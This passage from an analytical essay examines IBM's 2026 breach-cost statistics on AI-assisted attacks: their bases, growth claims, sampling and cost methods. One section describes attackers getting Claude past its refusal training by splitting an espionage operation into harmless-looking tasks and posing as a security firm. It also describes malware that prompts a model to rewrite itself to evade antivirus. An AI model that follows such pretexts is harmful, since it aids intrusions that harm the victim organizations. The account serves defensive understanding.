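AI replaces some of the skill and time a programmer needs to write malware. Criminals who can't program could already buy finished malware, so AI helps them most when they want to change it. For example, they can ask for a new version that does the same thing with different code. Antivirus software that looks for known files may miss the new version. Security software that watches behaviour has a better chance of catching it, because ransomware still has to lock many files. Backups that the attacker can't reach work as well as before.

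Malware that queries a language model doesn't have to contain all its instructions. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence team described one such program, PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state hacking group APT28 had used against Ukraine. The program was disguised as an image generator. It used a language model on the public platform Hugging Face to write commands for collecting documents and information about the computer, then ran those commands and sent the results to the attackers. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

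Google also described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that prompted Google's own model, Gemini, to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognize it. PROMPTFLUX was apparently still in development and could not yet break into a victim's network.

This kind of malware gives investigators unusually good evidence of AI use because the program contains its prompts to the model. Its dependence on the model is also a weakness. The company that runs the model can cancel the attacker's access, and the victim can block connections to AI services from computers that don't need them. Blocking gets harder as more office software uses the same services. An attacker could avoid the connection by including a model in the malware, but the file would be much larger and easier to notice.

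The study gives little support to the idea that AI is behind most ransomware. IBM reported that ransomware incidents rose from 34% to 39%, "with attackers increasingly using AI to automate and scale". If 39% of the 602 organizations had a ransomware incident, that is about 235, compared with roughly 16 breaches classed as AI-enabled malware. Even if all 16 involved ransomware, they would make up only about 7% of the ransomware cases. Other attackers may have used AI without the victim noticing, and some ransomware attacks that began with a deepfake may have been counted as deepfake attacks instead, but IBM's published figures don't show how many such cases there were.

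### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, the company's AI programming tool, to break into computer systems. The attack, which Anthropic disclosed that November, fits none of the three types IBM named. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese government sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organizations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

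People chose the targets and built a system that gave Claude its tasks. Claude then examined each target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected usernames and passwords. In successful intrusions, it also extracted private data and sorted it by intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

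Claude's training should have made it refuse. The attackers got around this by splitting the operation into small, harmless-looking tasks and telling Claude it worked for a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defences.

AI mainly replaced the labour of a team of hackers in this attack. The group relied heavily on ordinary security-testing tools, so the usual defences still applied, such as fixing known flaws and limiting what a stolen password gives access to. Defenders had less time to use them, because Claude could make several requests a second. But Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. Models have improved a great deal since then, so attackers today would probably have less checking to do.

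The evidence that the attackers used AI is much stronger than in the two payment frauds, because Anthropic could see their requests to Claude. But outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account, since it did not name the victims or publish technical traces that other investigators could look for. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence and used the case to recommend it.

The successful intrusions were data breaches by IBM's definition, because the attackers took private data. Anthropic gave no figure for the losses. It notified the affected organizations, so if any had taken part in Ponemon's study, they would have had good reason to report an AI-assisted breach.

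### Deception and technical intrusion

Deepfakes and phishing make up 62% of the AI-assisted attacks in the 2026 study, so about three in five relied mainly on deceiving people. Malware, at 19%, is the only plainly technical type. The remaining 19% could include intrusions like the one Anthropic described, which would bring the technical share to as much as 38%. Deceptive and technical attacks overlap, because malware often arrives in a deceptive email and a deepfake call can be the first step of a technical attack.

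AI-assisted breaches may not be unusual in relying on deception. Security Management reports that voice and text-message phishing accounted for 17% of attacks of every kind, and other social engineering for another 13%. This 17% is separate from the 17% for AI-generated phishing. If the two figures are shares of all breaches, as the equivalent figures were in 2025, deception started at least 30% of all breaches. Only 55% of breaches were malicious, so deception would have started about 55% of the malicious ones, not far below the 62% for AI-assisted attacks. If the figures are shares of malicious breaches only, AI-assisted attacks relied on deception about twice as often as malicious attacks overall.

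Attackers probably use AI for technical work more than these shares suggest, since victims rarely see that kind of use.

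## A quarter of which breaches: the share and its growth

IBM's "one in four" is a share of malicious breaches only. In the 2026 study, malicious attacks caused 55% of breaches, human error 23% and IT failure 22%, according to FM magazine.

Malicious breaches made up 55% of all breaches in the study, and a quarter of them were AI-assisted, so AI-assisted breaches were about 14% of the total, or roughly one in seven. About 83 of the roughly 331 malicious breaches were AI-assisted. Both counts are estimates calculated from IBM's rounded percentages.

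Both shares are correct. A security team can use the 25% to see how often the attackers who got in had used AI, as far as the victims could tell. The 14% is more useful to a company dividing its budget among all the ways it could lose data, since human error and IT failure together caused 45% of the breaches.

### Headlines without the word "malicious"

Many readers saw the finding without being told that it covers only malicious breaches. Fierce Network's *IBM* (2026) ran under the headline "1 in 4 security breaches are AI-enabled", though its text, reprinted from the start of IBM's press release, includes the word "malicious" in the first sentence. FM magazine left the word out of the line under its headline, but the article correctly limited the figure to malicious breaches. Security Management left it out of the opening sentence. A quarter of all breaches would be about 150 of the 602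 organizations instead of 83, so omitting the word overstates the number of AI-assisted breaches by about 80%.

Replacing "breaches" with "organizations" can mislead readers much more. The HIPAA Journal's *Global Data Breach Cost Rises 12% to Almost $5 Million* (2026) states that one in four organizations had an AI-driven breach in the past year, but Ponemon studied only organizations that had been breached. If 10% of all organizations have a breach in a given year (an invented figure) and 14% of those breaches are AI-assisted, then 1.4% of organizations have an AI-assisted breach, and "one in four" is about 18 times too high.

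IBM's wording made this mistake easy. The headline of its British release refers to "malicious UK breaches", but the text gives only shares of "organisations", so a journalist working from the release would not have known the right base.

Other writers kept the figure as a share of malicious breaches. Alston & Bird described it as one-quarter of malicious incidents. Southwick (2026), in *Cost of breaches*, came close with "more than a quarter of organizations reporting attacks", although the study included only attacks that had led to a breach.

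### What grew by 56%

The 56% almost certainly comes from dividing this year's 25% by the 16% that IBM reported in 2025. The result is 1.56, or an increase of 56%. The same change is a rise of nine percentage points. Relative growth sounds more dramatic when the starting share is small, as a comparison with other results from the two editions shows:

| Share reported by IBM | 2025 | 2026 | Rise in percentage points | Relative growth |
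|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious breaches | 51% | 55% | 4 | 8% |
| Ransomware incidents | 34% | 39% | 5 | 15% |
| Attacks on AI systems | 13% | 21% | 8 | 62% |
| AI-assisted breaches | 16% | 25% | 9 | 56% |
| Shadow AI incidents | 20% | 43% | 23 | 115% |

Attacks on AI systems grew faster than AI-assisted breaches in relative terms but by fewer percentage points. Hemenway writes that malicious attacks accounted for 55% of breaches, "up almost 8%". That is a relative increase from 51% the year before, but some readers will take it as percentage points and conclude that the earlier share was 47%.

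A bigger problem is that many people have reported the 56% growth in the share of malicious breaches involving AI-assisted attacks as growth in the number of attacks. IBM's report page labels it "Increase in AI-driven attacks", and the same claim appears in IBM's article on AI-powered adversaries and in the headline of Network World's *IBM* (2026).

The AI-assisted share of malicious breaches can rise even if the number of AI-assisted breaches falls. Suppose attackers used AI in 160 of 1,000 malicious breaches worldwide in one year, or 16%. If the share rose to 25% the next year but the total fell to 600, there would be 150 AI-assisted breaches, slightly fewer than before. If the total instead doubled to 2,000, there would be 500, more than three times as many. The study can't distinguish these cases, because Ponemon recruits about 600 organizations a year regardless of how many breaches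 happen. It also can't show growth in attacks, because it leaves out those that failed.

Two measurements can't show what kind of growth is under way, so they don't establish the "exponential increase in AI-based attacks" that Baker Donelson refers to. A line that rises nine percentage points a year fits them as well as an exponential curve does. A share also can't grow exponentially for long. At 56% a year, it would rise from 25% in 2026 to 39% in 2027, 61% in 2028, 95% in 2029 and an impossible 149% in 2030.

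### Was the 16% a share of malicious breaches too?

Limor Kessem, who leads cyber crisis management at IBM's X-Force, told Southwick that such a large increase was unexpected. But there may have been no increase, depending on what the 2025 figure measured.

In the 2025 edition, IBM wrote that 16% of "data breaches" involved attackers using AI. The figure appears in the summary, the key findings (also as "1 in 6" breaches) and the chapter on AI-driven attacks, and IBM never limited it to malicious breaches. IBM also reported in that edition that 51% of breaches were malicious, so it could have named that group as the base.

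The table shows what each possible base would mean. The first two rows take IBM's 2026 wording literally. The last row assumes that the British release was right about "organisations" and that both years' figures were shares of all organisations in the study.

| What IBM's percentages were shares of | AI-assisted share of all breaches, 2025 to 2026 | AI-assisted share of malicious breaches, 2025 to 2026 |
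|---|---|---|
| Malicious breaches in both years | 8% to 14% | 16% to 25% |
| All breaches in 2025, malicious breaches in 2026 | 16% to 14% | 31% to 25% |
| All breaches in both years | 16% to 25% | 31% to 45% |

If the base changed between the two editions, the "56% increase" compares shares of two different bases, and the number of AI-assisted breaches would have fallen from about 96 to 83. If the base was malicious breaches in both years, the number rose from about 49 to 83. That is a 69% increase, larger than 56% because the 2026 sample also contained more malicious breaches.

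Whether deepfake breaches doubled also depends on the base used for the percentages. If that base changed, deepfake breaches stayed at about 6% of all breaches, while AI-generated phishing fell from 6% to about 2%.

Both figures were most likely shares of malicious breaches. IBM analysed the data for both editions, and dividing a share of malicious breaches by a share of all breaches would be a basic error. Asking whether an attacker used AI also makes sense only if there was an attacker, so Ponemon may have asked only organizations that had a malicious breach. IBM could then have written "breaches" loosely in 2025, much as its British office wrote "organisations" in 2026. But if IBM was imprecise about what its percentages were shares of, it could also have compared the wrong two numbers.

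The least likely reading is that IBM calculated the share from all breaches in both years. Its main, Benelux and Indian releases all specify malicious breaches, as do several summaries from outside IBM.

The exact wording of Ponemon's 2025 question and the number of organizations that answered it would show whether the 2025 figure is a share of malicious breaches or of all breaches. The base was malicious breaches if about 306 organizations answered, and all breaches if all 600 did. IBM could also clarify this by republishing the figure with its base stated.

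### How Ponemon chose the organizations

Even with the same base in both years, the two editions cover different companies. In the 2025 edition, IBM called its sample "representative" but "nonstatistical". The sample therefore has no valid margins of error, which would show how far results might be off by chance. Calculating them requires a random sample, in which every organization has a known chance of selection, but Ponemon uses its judgment to choose which organizations to approach.

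IBM also acknowledged that nobody had tested for nonresponse bias, which arises when the organizations that decline to take part differ from those that agree. IBM raised this as a problem for the cost figures, but it could affect the AI figures too. The AI-assisted share would be too high if, for example, companies that fell for elaborate deepfakes were more willing to discuss their breaches than companies that left a database open to the internet.

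IBM believed that the 2025 sample leaned towards organizations with more mature privacy or security programs. These organizations probably investigate breaches more thoroughly, so they may recognize the use of AI more often. They may also stop more of the crude attacks, leaving a larger share of sophisticated ones among their breaches. Both effects would make the AI-assisted share higher in the study than among breached organizations in general. They would distort the share's growth less than the share itself, as long as the sample leaned the same way in both years.

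Two further warnings in the 2025 edition apply to any comparison between years. IBM left some organizational characteristics out of its analysis and could not say how much they might explain. It also noted that interviewees may not have given accurate or truthful answers.

### Could the rise be chance?

An illustrative calculation, which is not IBM's, can show whether the rise is large enough to take seriously. Assume that the samples were random, that both percentages were shares of malicious breaches, and that there were 306 malicious breaches in 2025 and 331 in 2026. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two shares would typically vary by chance, is then

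√(0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 306 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 331) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the rise would be nine points, give or take six.

Chance alone would therefore be an unlikely explanation. If the true share had not changed, a difference this large would appear in only about one pair of samples in 200. But the size of the rise would still be very uncertain. It could be anywhere from 3 to 15 points, and the relative growth could be from about 14% to 115%, so 56% is only a rough estimate.

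If the 2025 figure was instead a share of all breaches, the share fell from 16% to 14%. With samples of 600 and 602, that is a fall of about two points, give or take four, which could easily be chance.

Because the samples were not random, the calculation can't rule out that the two groups of companies differed from the start. Nine percent of 331 is about 30, so the rise amounts to about 30 more organizations reporting an AI-assisted breach than would have at the 2025 rate.

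A change in the mix of industries probably can't account for those 30. IBM reported that AI-assisted attacks were most concentrated in finance and energy, which made up 22% of the 2025 sample. Suppose attackers used AI in 30% of malicious breaches in those two sectors and 12% elsewhere. If the malicious breaches had the same industry mix as the sample, the overall share would be 16%, matching the 2025 figure. Finance and energy would have to make up 72% of the 2026 sample for the mix alone to raise that share to 25%. Ponemon matches its samples by industry, so a shift that large is very unlikely.

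Differences that Ponemon does not match for, such as how well a company investigates or how interested it is in AI, are harder to dismiss. The 2025 edition was subtitled *The AI Oversight Gap*, and the interviews for the 2026 edition came after it, so the study might have attracted more companies with experiences of AI to report.

Ponemon's interview questions may also have changed. In the 2025 edition, IBM named only phishing and deepfakes as types of AI-driven attack. In 2026 it added malware, which accounts for about 16 of the 83 cases. If interviewers mentioned malware for the first time in 2026, some of those organizations might have answered no to the 2025 questions.

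Victims' growing awareness of AI attacks would raise the reported share even in a random sample, so it is the strongest alternative to the explanation that attackers used AI more. Both could have happened, since people hear more about AI attacks when there are more of them.

Ponemon could separate some of these explanations by interviewing the same companies' security teams about the same described incidents in successive years. If the teams blamed AI more often the second time, the increase would have to come from a change in the teams.

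### National figures based on a handful of companies

IBM's regional offices published their own versions of this figure, based on far fewer cases. According to IBM's Benelux release, AI enabled 26% of malicious breaches in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The Benelux sample had 34 organizations. If 55% of them had a malicious breach, as in the whole study, then AI enabled about five of roughly 19 malicious breaches.

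One more AI-assisted breach would have raised the Benelux share to 32%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 21%. Even if the 19 breaches had been a random sample, the true share could have been from about 12% to 49%.

The British and Indian figures are only slightly more reliable. Britain supplied 8% of the organizations in the 2025 study and India 9%. If those proportions held in 2026, the 22% for Britain represents about six companies and IBM's 26% for India about eight. One more case in Britain would have made the two shares equal, so the figures don't show that attackers use AI more in India.

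Figures for one industry within a region can be based on even fewer organizations. The Benelux release gives an average breach cost of €7.03 million for the communications sector. Communications companies made up 6% of the worldwide sample in 2025, and the same share of 34 organizations would be about two.

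## How the cost of a breach is calculated

The costs of a data breach fall on several departments over several years, and some of them are lost sales. Ponemon therefore uses activity-based costing, in which it lists the activities that a breach sets off, assigns a cost to each and adds them up.

### From activities to an average

IBM explained its method in the 2025 edition. After talking to experts, Ponemon chose a fixed list of activities, limited to those with a large effect on cost. For each activity, the interviewee marks a point on a number line instead of stating an exact amount. IBM says this protects confidentiality and makes organizations more willing to answer.

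The interviewee then gives a separate estimate of indirect and opportunity costs. Indirect costs include the hours that employees spend on the breach. Opportunity costs are gains the company missed, such as purchases that customers would have made if they hadn't left. Ponemon checks the answers for consistency and completeness, but IBM does not mention comparing them with invoices or accounts.

The activities fall into four categories:

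| Category | Examples | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | Forensic investigation, audits, crisis management, briefing the board | $1.47 million |
| Notification | Letters and calls to the people affected, contact with regulators | $0.39 million |
| Post-breach response | Help lines, credit monitoring, lawyers, fines, discounts | $1.20 million |
| Lost business | Downtime, lost customers, damage to reputation | $1.38 million |

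In 2026, detection and lost business together made up about $3.18 million of the $4.99 million average breach cost, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Each rose by more than 11%, so detection must have cost about $1.6 million and lost business about $1.5 million. Post-breach response and notification made up the remaining $1.81 million, about 14% more than in 2025.

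On its report page, IBM attributes the record average cost to detection, escalation and lost business. These accounted for about 60% of the increase, less than their 64% share of the 2025 total, so the other two categories grew faster.

Ponemon calculates the global average by adding up the totals for all the organizations and dividing by the number of organizations, so a breach of 3,000 records counts as much as one of 100,000. The published 2025 figures confirm this, since multiplying each country's average by its share of the sample and adding the results gives $4.44 million, the average IBM announced.

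### One company's breach

Suppose an attacker persuades an online retailer's help desk to reset a password and steals 30,000 customer records. With invented amounts, the retailer's costs might look like this:

| Category | Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | Outside forensic firm | $350,000 | Invoice |
| Detection and escalation | 2,000 hours of staff time at $75 an hour | $150,000 | Estimate |
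| Notification | Letters and emails to customers | $60,000 | Invoice |
| Notification | Advice on which regulators to inform | $90,000 | Invoice |
| Post-breach response | Call centre and credit monitoring | $180,000 | Invoice |
| Post-breach response | Lawyers | $220,000 | Invoice |
| Post-breach response | Fine the retailer expects to pay | $250,000 | Estimate |
| Lost business | Sales missed while the website was down | $300,000 | Estimate |
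| Lost business | 1,500 customers who left, at $400 each | $600,000 | Estimate |
| Lost business | New customers put off by the news | $300,000 | Estimate |
| **Total** | | **$2,500,000** | |

Of the total, $900,000, or 36%, appears on invoices. The largest item, lost customers, is also one of the least certain. Some customers leave every year, so the retailer has to guess how many left because of the breach and what they would have spent. A guess of 3,000 customers instead of 1,500 would raise the total by $600,000, or 24%.

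The $300,000 in missed sales could also overstate the retailer's loss. IBM's lost-business category includes lost revenue, but the retailer still has the goods it didn't sell. If it normally keeps 25 cents of each dollar after paying for the goods and delivery, it loses about $75,000. The loss is smaller still if some shoppers come back the next day.

Interviewees also have to estimate future costs. In the 2019 edition, Ponemon found that 67% of the cost of a breach came in the first year, 22% in the second and 11% later. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, cites these figures in its 2020 review of cost studies, *Cost of a Cyber Incident*. The breaches in the 2026 study were at most 17 months old when IBM published the results, so many lawsuits and fines were probably still pending.

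### What the total leaves out or distorts

Ponemon leaves out very small breaches, which raises its average cost, and very large ones, which lowers it. IBM doesn't publish enough data to show which effect is stronger.

IBM warns against using its cost per record to estimate the cost of a breach involving millions of records. In 2025 that cost was $160 for customers' personal information. At this rate, the 2013 breach at the American retailer Target, which affected 70 million customers, would have cost $11.2 billion. eWeek put Target's actual costs by 2016 at no less than $291 million, or about $4 per customer. Much of the work after a breach, such as finding out how the attacker got in, costs about the same however many records the attacker took.

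IBM's list of activities doesn't include paying a ransom or sending money to a fraudster. The €95 million that left Fideuram, for example, doesn't clearly fit any of the four categories. IBM also leaves out spending on security governance that laws such as Europe's data protection regulation may encourage.

The total also leaves out losses to customers and the public, because Ponemon asks only about costs to the organization. If a thief uses a stolen identity to take out a loan, the total doesn't include the weeks the victim may spend sorting it out. Some of the costs it does include are gains for somebody else, since a fine goes to the government and a customer who leaves may buy from a competitor. The total therefore can't serve as an estimate of what breaches cost society.

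Exchange rates can change the average even if no company's costs change. Ponemon converts costs into dollars, and for the 2025 edition it used the rates for 1 March 2025. If the euro rose from $1.04 to $1.17 between two editions, a breach costing €4 million would go from $4.16 million to $4.68 million, an increase of 12.5%. Ponemon Institute (2017), by contrast, reported a 10% fall in the average cost and noted that conversion had lowered the estimates, especially for companies in Britain, Germany, France and Italy.

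Exchange rates can't explain all of the 12% rise in 2026, because the American average, which needs no conversion, rose by about as much, from $10.22 million to $11.5 million.

The 2026 average cost of a breach is a record, but inflation may account for the increase. The previous record, $4.88 million in 2024, was only 2% lower, and IBM's account of its method doesn't mention adjusting for inflation. If the figures are unadjusted and prices rose by more than about 1.1% a year between the two editions, the average breach cost less in real terms in 2026 than in 2024.

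### Why the average is higher than the typical loss

The average that IBM publishes is a mean, the sum of all the costs divided by the number of organizations. The median is the middle cost, with half the organizations losing less and half losing more. A few enormous losses can raise the mean far above the median.

Suppose five companies lose $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $400,000 and $24 million. The mean is $5 million, although four of the five lost less than a tenth of that. The median is $300,000. If the largest loss doubled, the mean would rise to $9.8 million and the median would stay the same.

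CISA gives a real example from a set of 103 incidents at public bodies, including the breach at the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the US government's civilian workforce. The original data for that breach left out contracts for long-term credit monitoring and identity protection. Including them brought its cost to about $761 million, and this one correction raised the mean for all 103 incidents from about $2 million to almost $7.3 million.

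An insurer covering thousands of companies needs the mean, because its total payout depends on the rare huge losses as well as the ordinary ones. A company that wants to know what a breach would probably cost needs the median, along with some idea of how bad the worst cases are.

IBM's headline cost figures are all means, including the $6 million for AI-assisted breaches. The 2025 country figures suggest that most organizations lost less than that year's mean of $4.44 million. Only the United States, the Middle East, Benelux and Canada had averages above it, and they accounted for 28% of the organizations. Without the United States, which accounted for 11%, the mean would have been about $3.7 million.

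The gap between mean and median is probably smaller in IBM's study than in many others, because Ponemon excludes the very largest breaches. But this doesn't remove every extreme loss, since a breach of 50,000 records can still lead to a ruinous lawsuit or a month without sales.

### Criticism of breach-cost surveys

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, a 2011 paper by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, concluded that nobody should place any faith in existing survey estimates of cybercrime losses. It argued that a few large, unchecked answers often determine the result. Respondents can't report a loss below zero, but they can exaggerate one without limit, so the errors don't cancel out.

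Researchers running the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft discarded two respondents' answers. Including those answers would have added $37.3 billion to the national estimate, roughly tripling it.

Most of the surveys that Florêncio and Herley examined asked members of the public about their losses and extrapolated the answers to a whole country. If 1,000 people represent 200 million, one person who reports losing $50,000 adds $10 billion to the total. IBM's average avoids this problem because Ponemon interviews only organizations that have had a breach and IBM doesn't turn the average into a national total.

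Unchecked answers can still distort IBM's averages, especially for small groups. If one organization overstated its costs by $20 million, the 2026 average for all 602 organizations would rise by only about $33,000, but the average for the 34 in Benelux would rise by almost $600,000.

Florêncio and Herley recommended ignoring surveys that don't disclose their methods and discarding estimates that come without a median or another measure of how concentrated the losses are. IBM's headline average comes without such a measure. CISA's review suggests that the study also didn't disclose its methods, at least in the editions up to 2019.

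CISA described Ponemon's method as an undocumented "black box". Ponemon derives the costs from interviewees' estimates in a way it hasn't published, so CISA couldn't tell which results summarized the answers and which came from further calculations. CISA also found that the 2017 American edition gave the share for lost business as 55% in one place and 49% in another.

That edition covered 63 companies, yet Ponemon published the effects of 20 factors on the cost of a breach. CISA suspected that Ponemon had estimated all 20 effects from those 63 cases, which would make the individual estimates unreliable. The 2026 study is much larger, but the same question applies to figures such as the almost $2 million that IBM says AI security tools save. IBM would need to publish the calculation to answer it.

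CISA also declined to compare Ponemon's averages from year to year. When losses are this uneven, a few expensive breaches can raise one year's average even if the cost of a typical breach hasn't changed. CISA recommended combining several years of data and publishing the spread of costs as well as the mean.

Some of these critics' colleagues were less dismissive of surveys. Shostack (2011), in *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, proposed "a small exception" to Florêncio and Herley's verdict, although he had co-written a book that called security surveys too flawed to be useful as evidence. I think an exception is easiest to defend for costs the interviewee can look up, such as a forensic firm's invoice, and hardest for damage to reputation, which nobody at the company has measured.

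### What other sources find

Researchers have also estimated costs from public records and insurance claims. Comparing the results requires knowing which incidents and losses each source includes.

RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) describes a study by the economist Sasha Romanosky, who used a commercial database of about 12,000 incidents. The database company, Advisen, collected costs from news reports, court records and other public sources. Only 921 of the incidents had a known cost, and 602 of those were data breaches. The number of organizations in IBM's study is also 602, by coincidence. The costs in Advisen's database usually exclude lost revenue and damage to reputation.

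Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which CISA sponsored, uses a later version of the same database. The study covers ransomware, system failures and other incidents as well as data breaches. Indirect losses are again mostly missing, so Cyentia calls its estimates conservative. Unlike IBM, Cyentia adjusts for inflation.

NetDiligence, a company that studies cyber insurance claims, gets its figures from insurers. Insurers may have better records of what a victim spent, but they don't cover every kind of loss. They also may not hear about incidents that cost less than the amount the policyholder must pay first. That amount was as high as $15 million in NetDiligence's 2019 study, which also excluded the cost of losing customers.

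| Source | Incidents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2026 | 602 breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records | $4.99 million | Not in the headline findings |
| Romanosky, 2016 | 602 data breaches with public costs | $5.87 million | $170,000 |
| Cyentia Institute, 2025 | Incidents of all kinds, 2015–2024 | $14 million | $603,000 |
| NetDiligence, 2019, smaller organizations | 2,003 insurance claims | $178,000 | $48,000 |
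| NetDiligence, 2019, large organizations | 78 insurance claims | $5.55 million | $1 million |

Romanosky's RAND study attracted attention because its typical breach cost was much lower than Ponemon's. Insurance Journal (2016) contrasted it with Ponemon's figure of $3.5 million, which came from 314 companies. Romanosky's lower figure was a median, while Ponemon's was a mean. The mean in Romanosky's study was $5.87 million, which is higher than Ponemon's.

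Ponemon's averages include lost business, but that explains only a small part of the gap between them and Romanosky's median of $170,000. In the 2017 American edition, removing lost business and opportunity costs lowered the average from $7.35 million to $3.32 million. That is still about 20 times Romanosky's median, so most of the gap must come from comparing a mean with a median and from differences in the breaches.

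The mean loss in the claims from large organizations was $5.55 million, close to IBM's figure, but half of these organizations lost less than $1 million. The largest loss, $80 million, came from a network outage, and removing it would lower the mean to about $4.6 million. IBM's median could be higher than $1 million, because Ponemon includes lost business and excludes very small breaches.

In more recent data, the typical loss is closer to IBM's average. Cyentia estimates that the median loss rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024. The 2024 figure could change as more of that year's incidents become public, but it makes Romanosky's $170,000 look out of date as a guide to current losses.

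The cost of a breach varies greatly with the type of incident. Cyentia's 2024 median was $3.2 million for ransomware and $1.3 million for system intrusions, in which someone gains unauthorized access. For accidental disclosures and misuse by insiders, the median was $6,900, and 90% of these incidents cost less than $1.6 million. In IBM's 2025 edition, breaches caused by employees' mistakes cost an average of $3.62 million. Ponemon's minimum breach size and its inclusion of lost business would explain some of that difference, but IBM's averages are probably a much poorer guide to the cost of an ordinary accident than to that of a serious attack.

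## Whether AI makes a breach more expensive

In 2025, IBM put the average cost of an AI-assisted breach at $4.49 million, close to the $4.44 million average for all breaches. A year later, the average for AI-assisted breaches had risen about 35% to $6.04 million, while the average for all breaches had risen 12% to $4.99 million. Over the same period, the cost of shadow AI incidents, which can happen without an attacker, rose 16% from $4.63 million to $5.39 million, according to Baker Donelson.

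The USD 1 million gap is a difference between two average costs, so it measures the effect of AI only if the two groups of breaches were otherwise alike. IBM presents it as the effect of AI, writing in its article on AI-powered adversaries that AI-driven attacks were "adding an average of USD 1 million per breach". Palmer and Underhill repeated the claim.

Hemenway wrote that AI-driven attacks added about $1 million to bring the overall average to $4.99 million, which can't be right because that average rose by only $0.55 million. If AI added $1 million to each of the roughly 83 AI-assisted breaches, the total of $83 million would raise the average across all 602 organizations by about $0.14 million. So even if IBM is right about the $1 million, AI explains only about a quarter of the year's increase, and the average cost of a breach would still have risen 9% without it.

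### Cost per breach and total damage

The total damage from AI-assisted breaches depends on how many there are and what each one costs. The table below gives an illustrative calculation from IBM's rounded figures. It has two rows for 2025 because IBM's 16% figure for that year could be a share of malicious breaches or of all breaches.

| Year | AI-assisted breaches per 100 breaches of all kinds | Average cost | Total cost |
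|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, if 16% of malicious breaches | 8 | $4.49 million | $37 million |
| 2025, if 16% of all breaches | 16 | $4.49 million | $72 million |
| 2026 | 14 | $6.04 million | $83 million |

The total either more than doubled or rose by about 16%. In 2026, AI-assisted breaches accounted for 14% of all breaches and 17% of the cost.

AI may have caused only part of that $83 million in damage. If the same attackers would have broken in anyway, AI added at most the extra million for each of 14 breaches, or $14 million. If none of them could have succeeded without AI, it caused the whole $83 million. The true figure is probably in between, but victims rarely know what an attacker could have done without AI.

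AI could also increase the total damage while lowering the average cost of a breach, so a lower average wouldn't necessarily mean that the problem had shrunk. Suppose attackers breach 100 large companies, which lose $6 million each, for a total of $600 million. Then AI makes it worthwhile to attack small companies too, and the attackers also breach 300 of those, which lose $1 million each. The total rises to $900 million, but the average falls to $2.25 million.

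### Comparing attacks with attacks

IBM's claim that AI makes a breach more expensive depends on three premises: AI-assisted breaches cost more than comparable breaches without AI, the difference isn't due to which organizations the attackers hit, and AI changes something that raises costs, such as how fast attackers work, how much they reach or how long victims take to notice.

The average cost of all breaches is a poor baseline for judging the cost of AI-assisted ones. It includes accidents, which cost less than attacks and so make the gap look bigger, but it also includes the AI-assisted breaches themselves, which makes the gap look smaller.

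*The Rising Cost of Trusted Access* (2026), from Enzoic, which sells software that checks for stolen passwords, gives a better comparison from IBM's full report. It puts the average cost of malicious breaches without AI at $5.03 million. Alston & Bird also compare AI-driven attacks with "traditional malicious attacks" and put the difference in cost at about $1 million.

| Comparison group | Average cost | Gap to AI-assisted breaches |
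|---|---|---|
| All breaches | $4.99 million | $1.05 million |
| All breaches except AI-assisted ones (calculated) | $4.82 million | $1.22 million |
| Malicious breaches without AI | $5.03 million | $1.01 million |

The two flaws in IBM's comparison nearly cancel out, so the gap is still about $1 million when attacks are compared with attacks.

IBM's average costs by entry route (how a breach began) allow a rough comparison between AI-assisted breaches and other malicious ones. The most expensive route, voice and text-message phishing, averaged $5.29 million. (The HIPAA Journal gives $5.9 million, but three other summaries give $5.29 million.) If the routes cover all malicious breaches, then malicious breaches averaged at most $5.29 million. The AI-assisted quarter averaged $6.04 million, so the rest averaged at most about $5.04 million.

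Enzoic's $5.03 million only just fits under that limit. It would mean that nearly every route cost as much as the most expensive one, but breaches that began with abuse of valid accounts averaged $5.07 million. The averages for entry routes may therefore include some cheaper breaches that IBM attributes to human error. If they don't, malicious breaches without AI cost less than Enzoic reports, and the gap is slightly larger.

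The same figures show that a preference for attack routes that lead to more expensive breaches can't fully explain the gap. If all attackers with AI had used voice and text-message phishing, and AI made no difference to the cost, their breaches would have averaged $5.29 million, which is $0.75 million less than the actual average for AI-assisted breaches.

### A gap that appeared within a year

In 2025, AI-assisted breaches may have cost slightly less than other attacks. They averaged $4.49 million, and 72% of them involved phishing or deepfakes. Phishing breaches of all kinds averaged $4.80 million, and breaches by malicious insiders and through suppliers cost over $4.9 million. Only a few kinds of attack, such as exploiting software flaws, averaged less than AI-assisted ones.

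AI apparently didn't make breaches more expensive in 2025. If it does now, the reason may be that AI had improved a great deal by the time of the 2026 study, which gave attackers better tools. Alternatively, a few very expensive breaches may have happened to fall into the AI-assisted group.

A few very expensive breaches could explain most of the gap, which amounts to about $84 million across 83 breaches. If four of them cost $25 million each instead of $5 million, they would account for $80 million of it, and the other 79 would cost about the same as attacks without AI.

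How likely this is depends on how much the cost varies from breach to breach. The usual measure is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a single breach tends to be from the average. If the samples were random, the 95% margin of error for the gap would be about

2 × √(1/83 + 1/248) ≈ 0.25

times the standard deviation. A gap of $1.01 million is larger than this margin only if the standard deviation is below about $4 million. IBM doesn't give the standard deviation with its headline figures, but it could easily be higher than that, because the average is $4.99 million and a few breaches usually cost far more than the rest. The evidence that AI-assisted breaches cost more is therefore weaker than the evidence that victims reported more of them.

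### American companies and banks

Breaches in the United States cost an average of $11.5 million in 2026. FM magazine reports that higher business costs and regulatory fines contributed to that figure. Neither depends much on the attacker's tools, so a group of breaches with many American victims will have a high average cost whether or not the attackers used AI.

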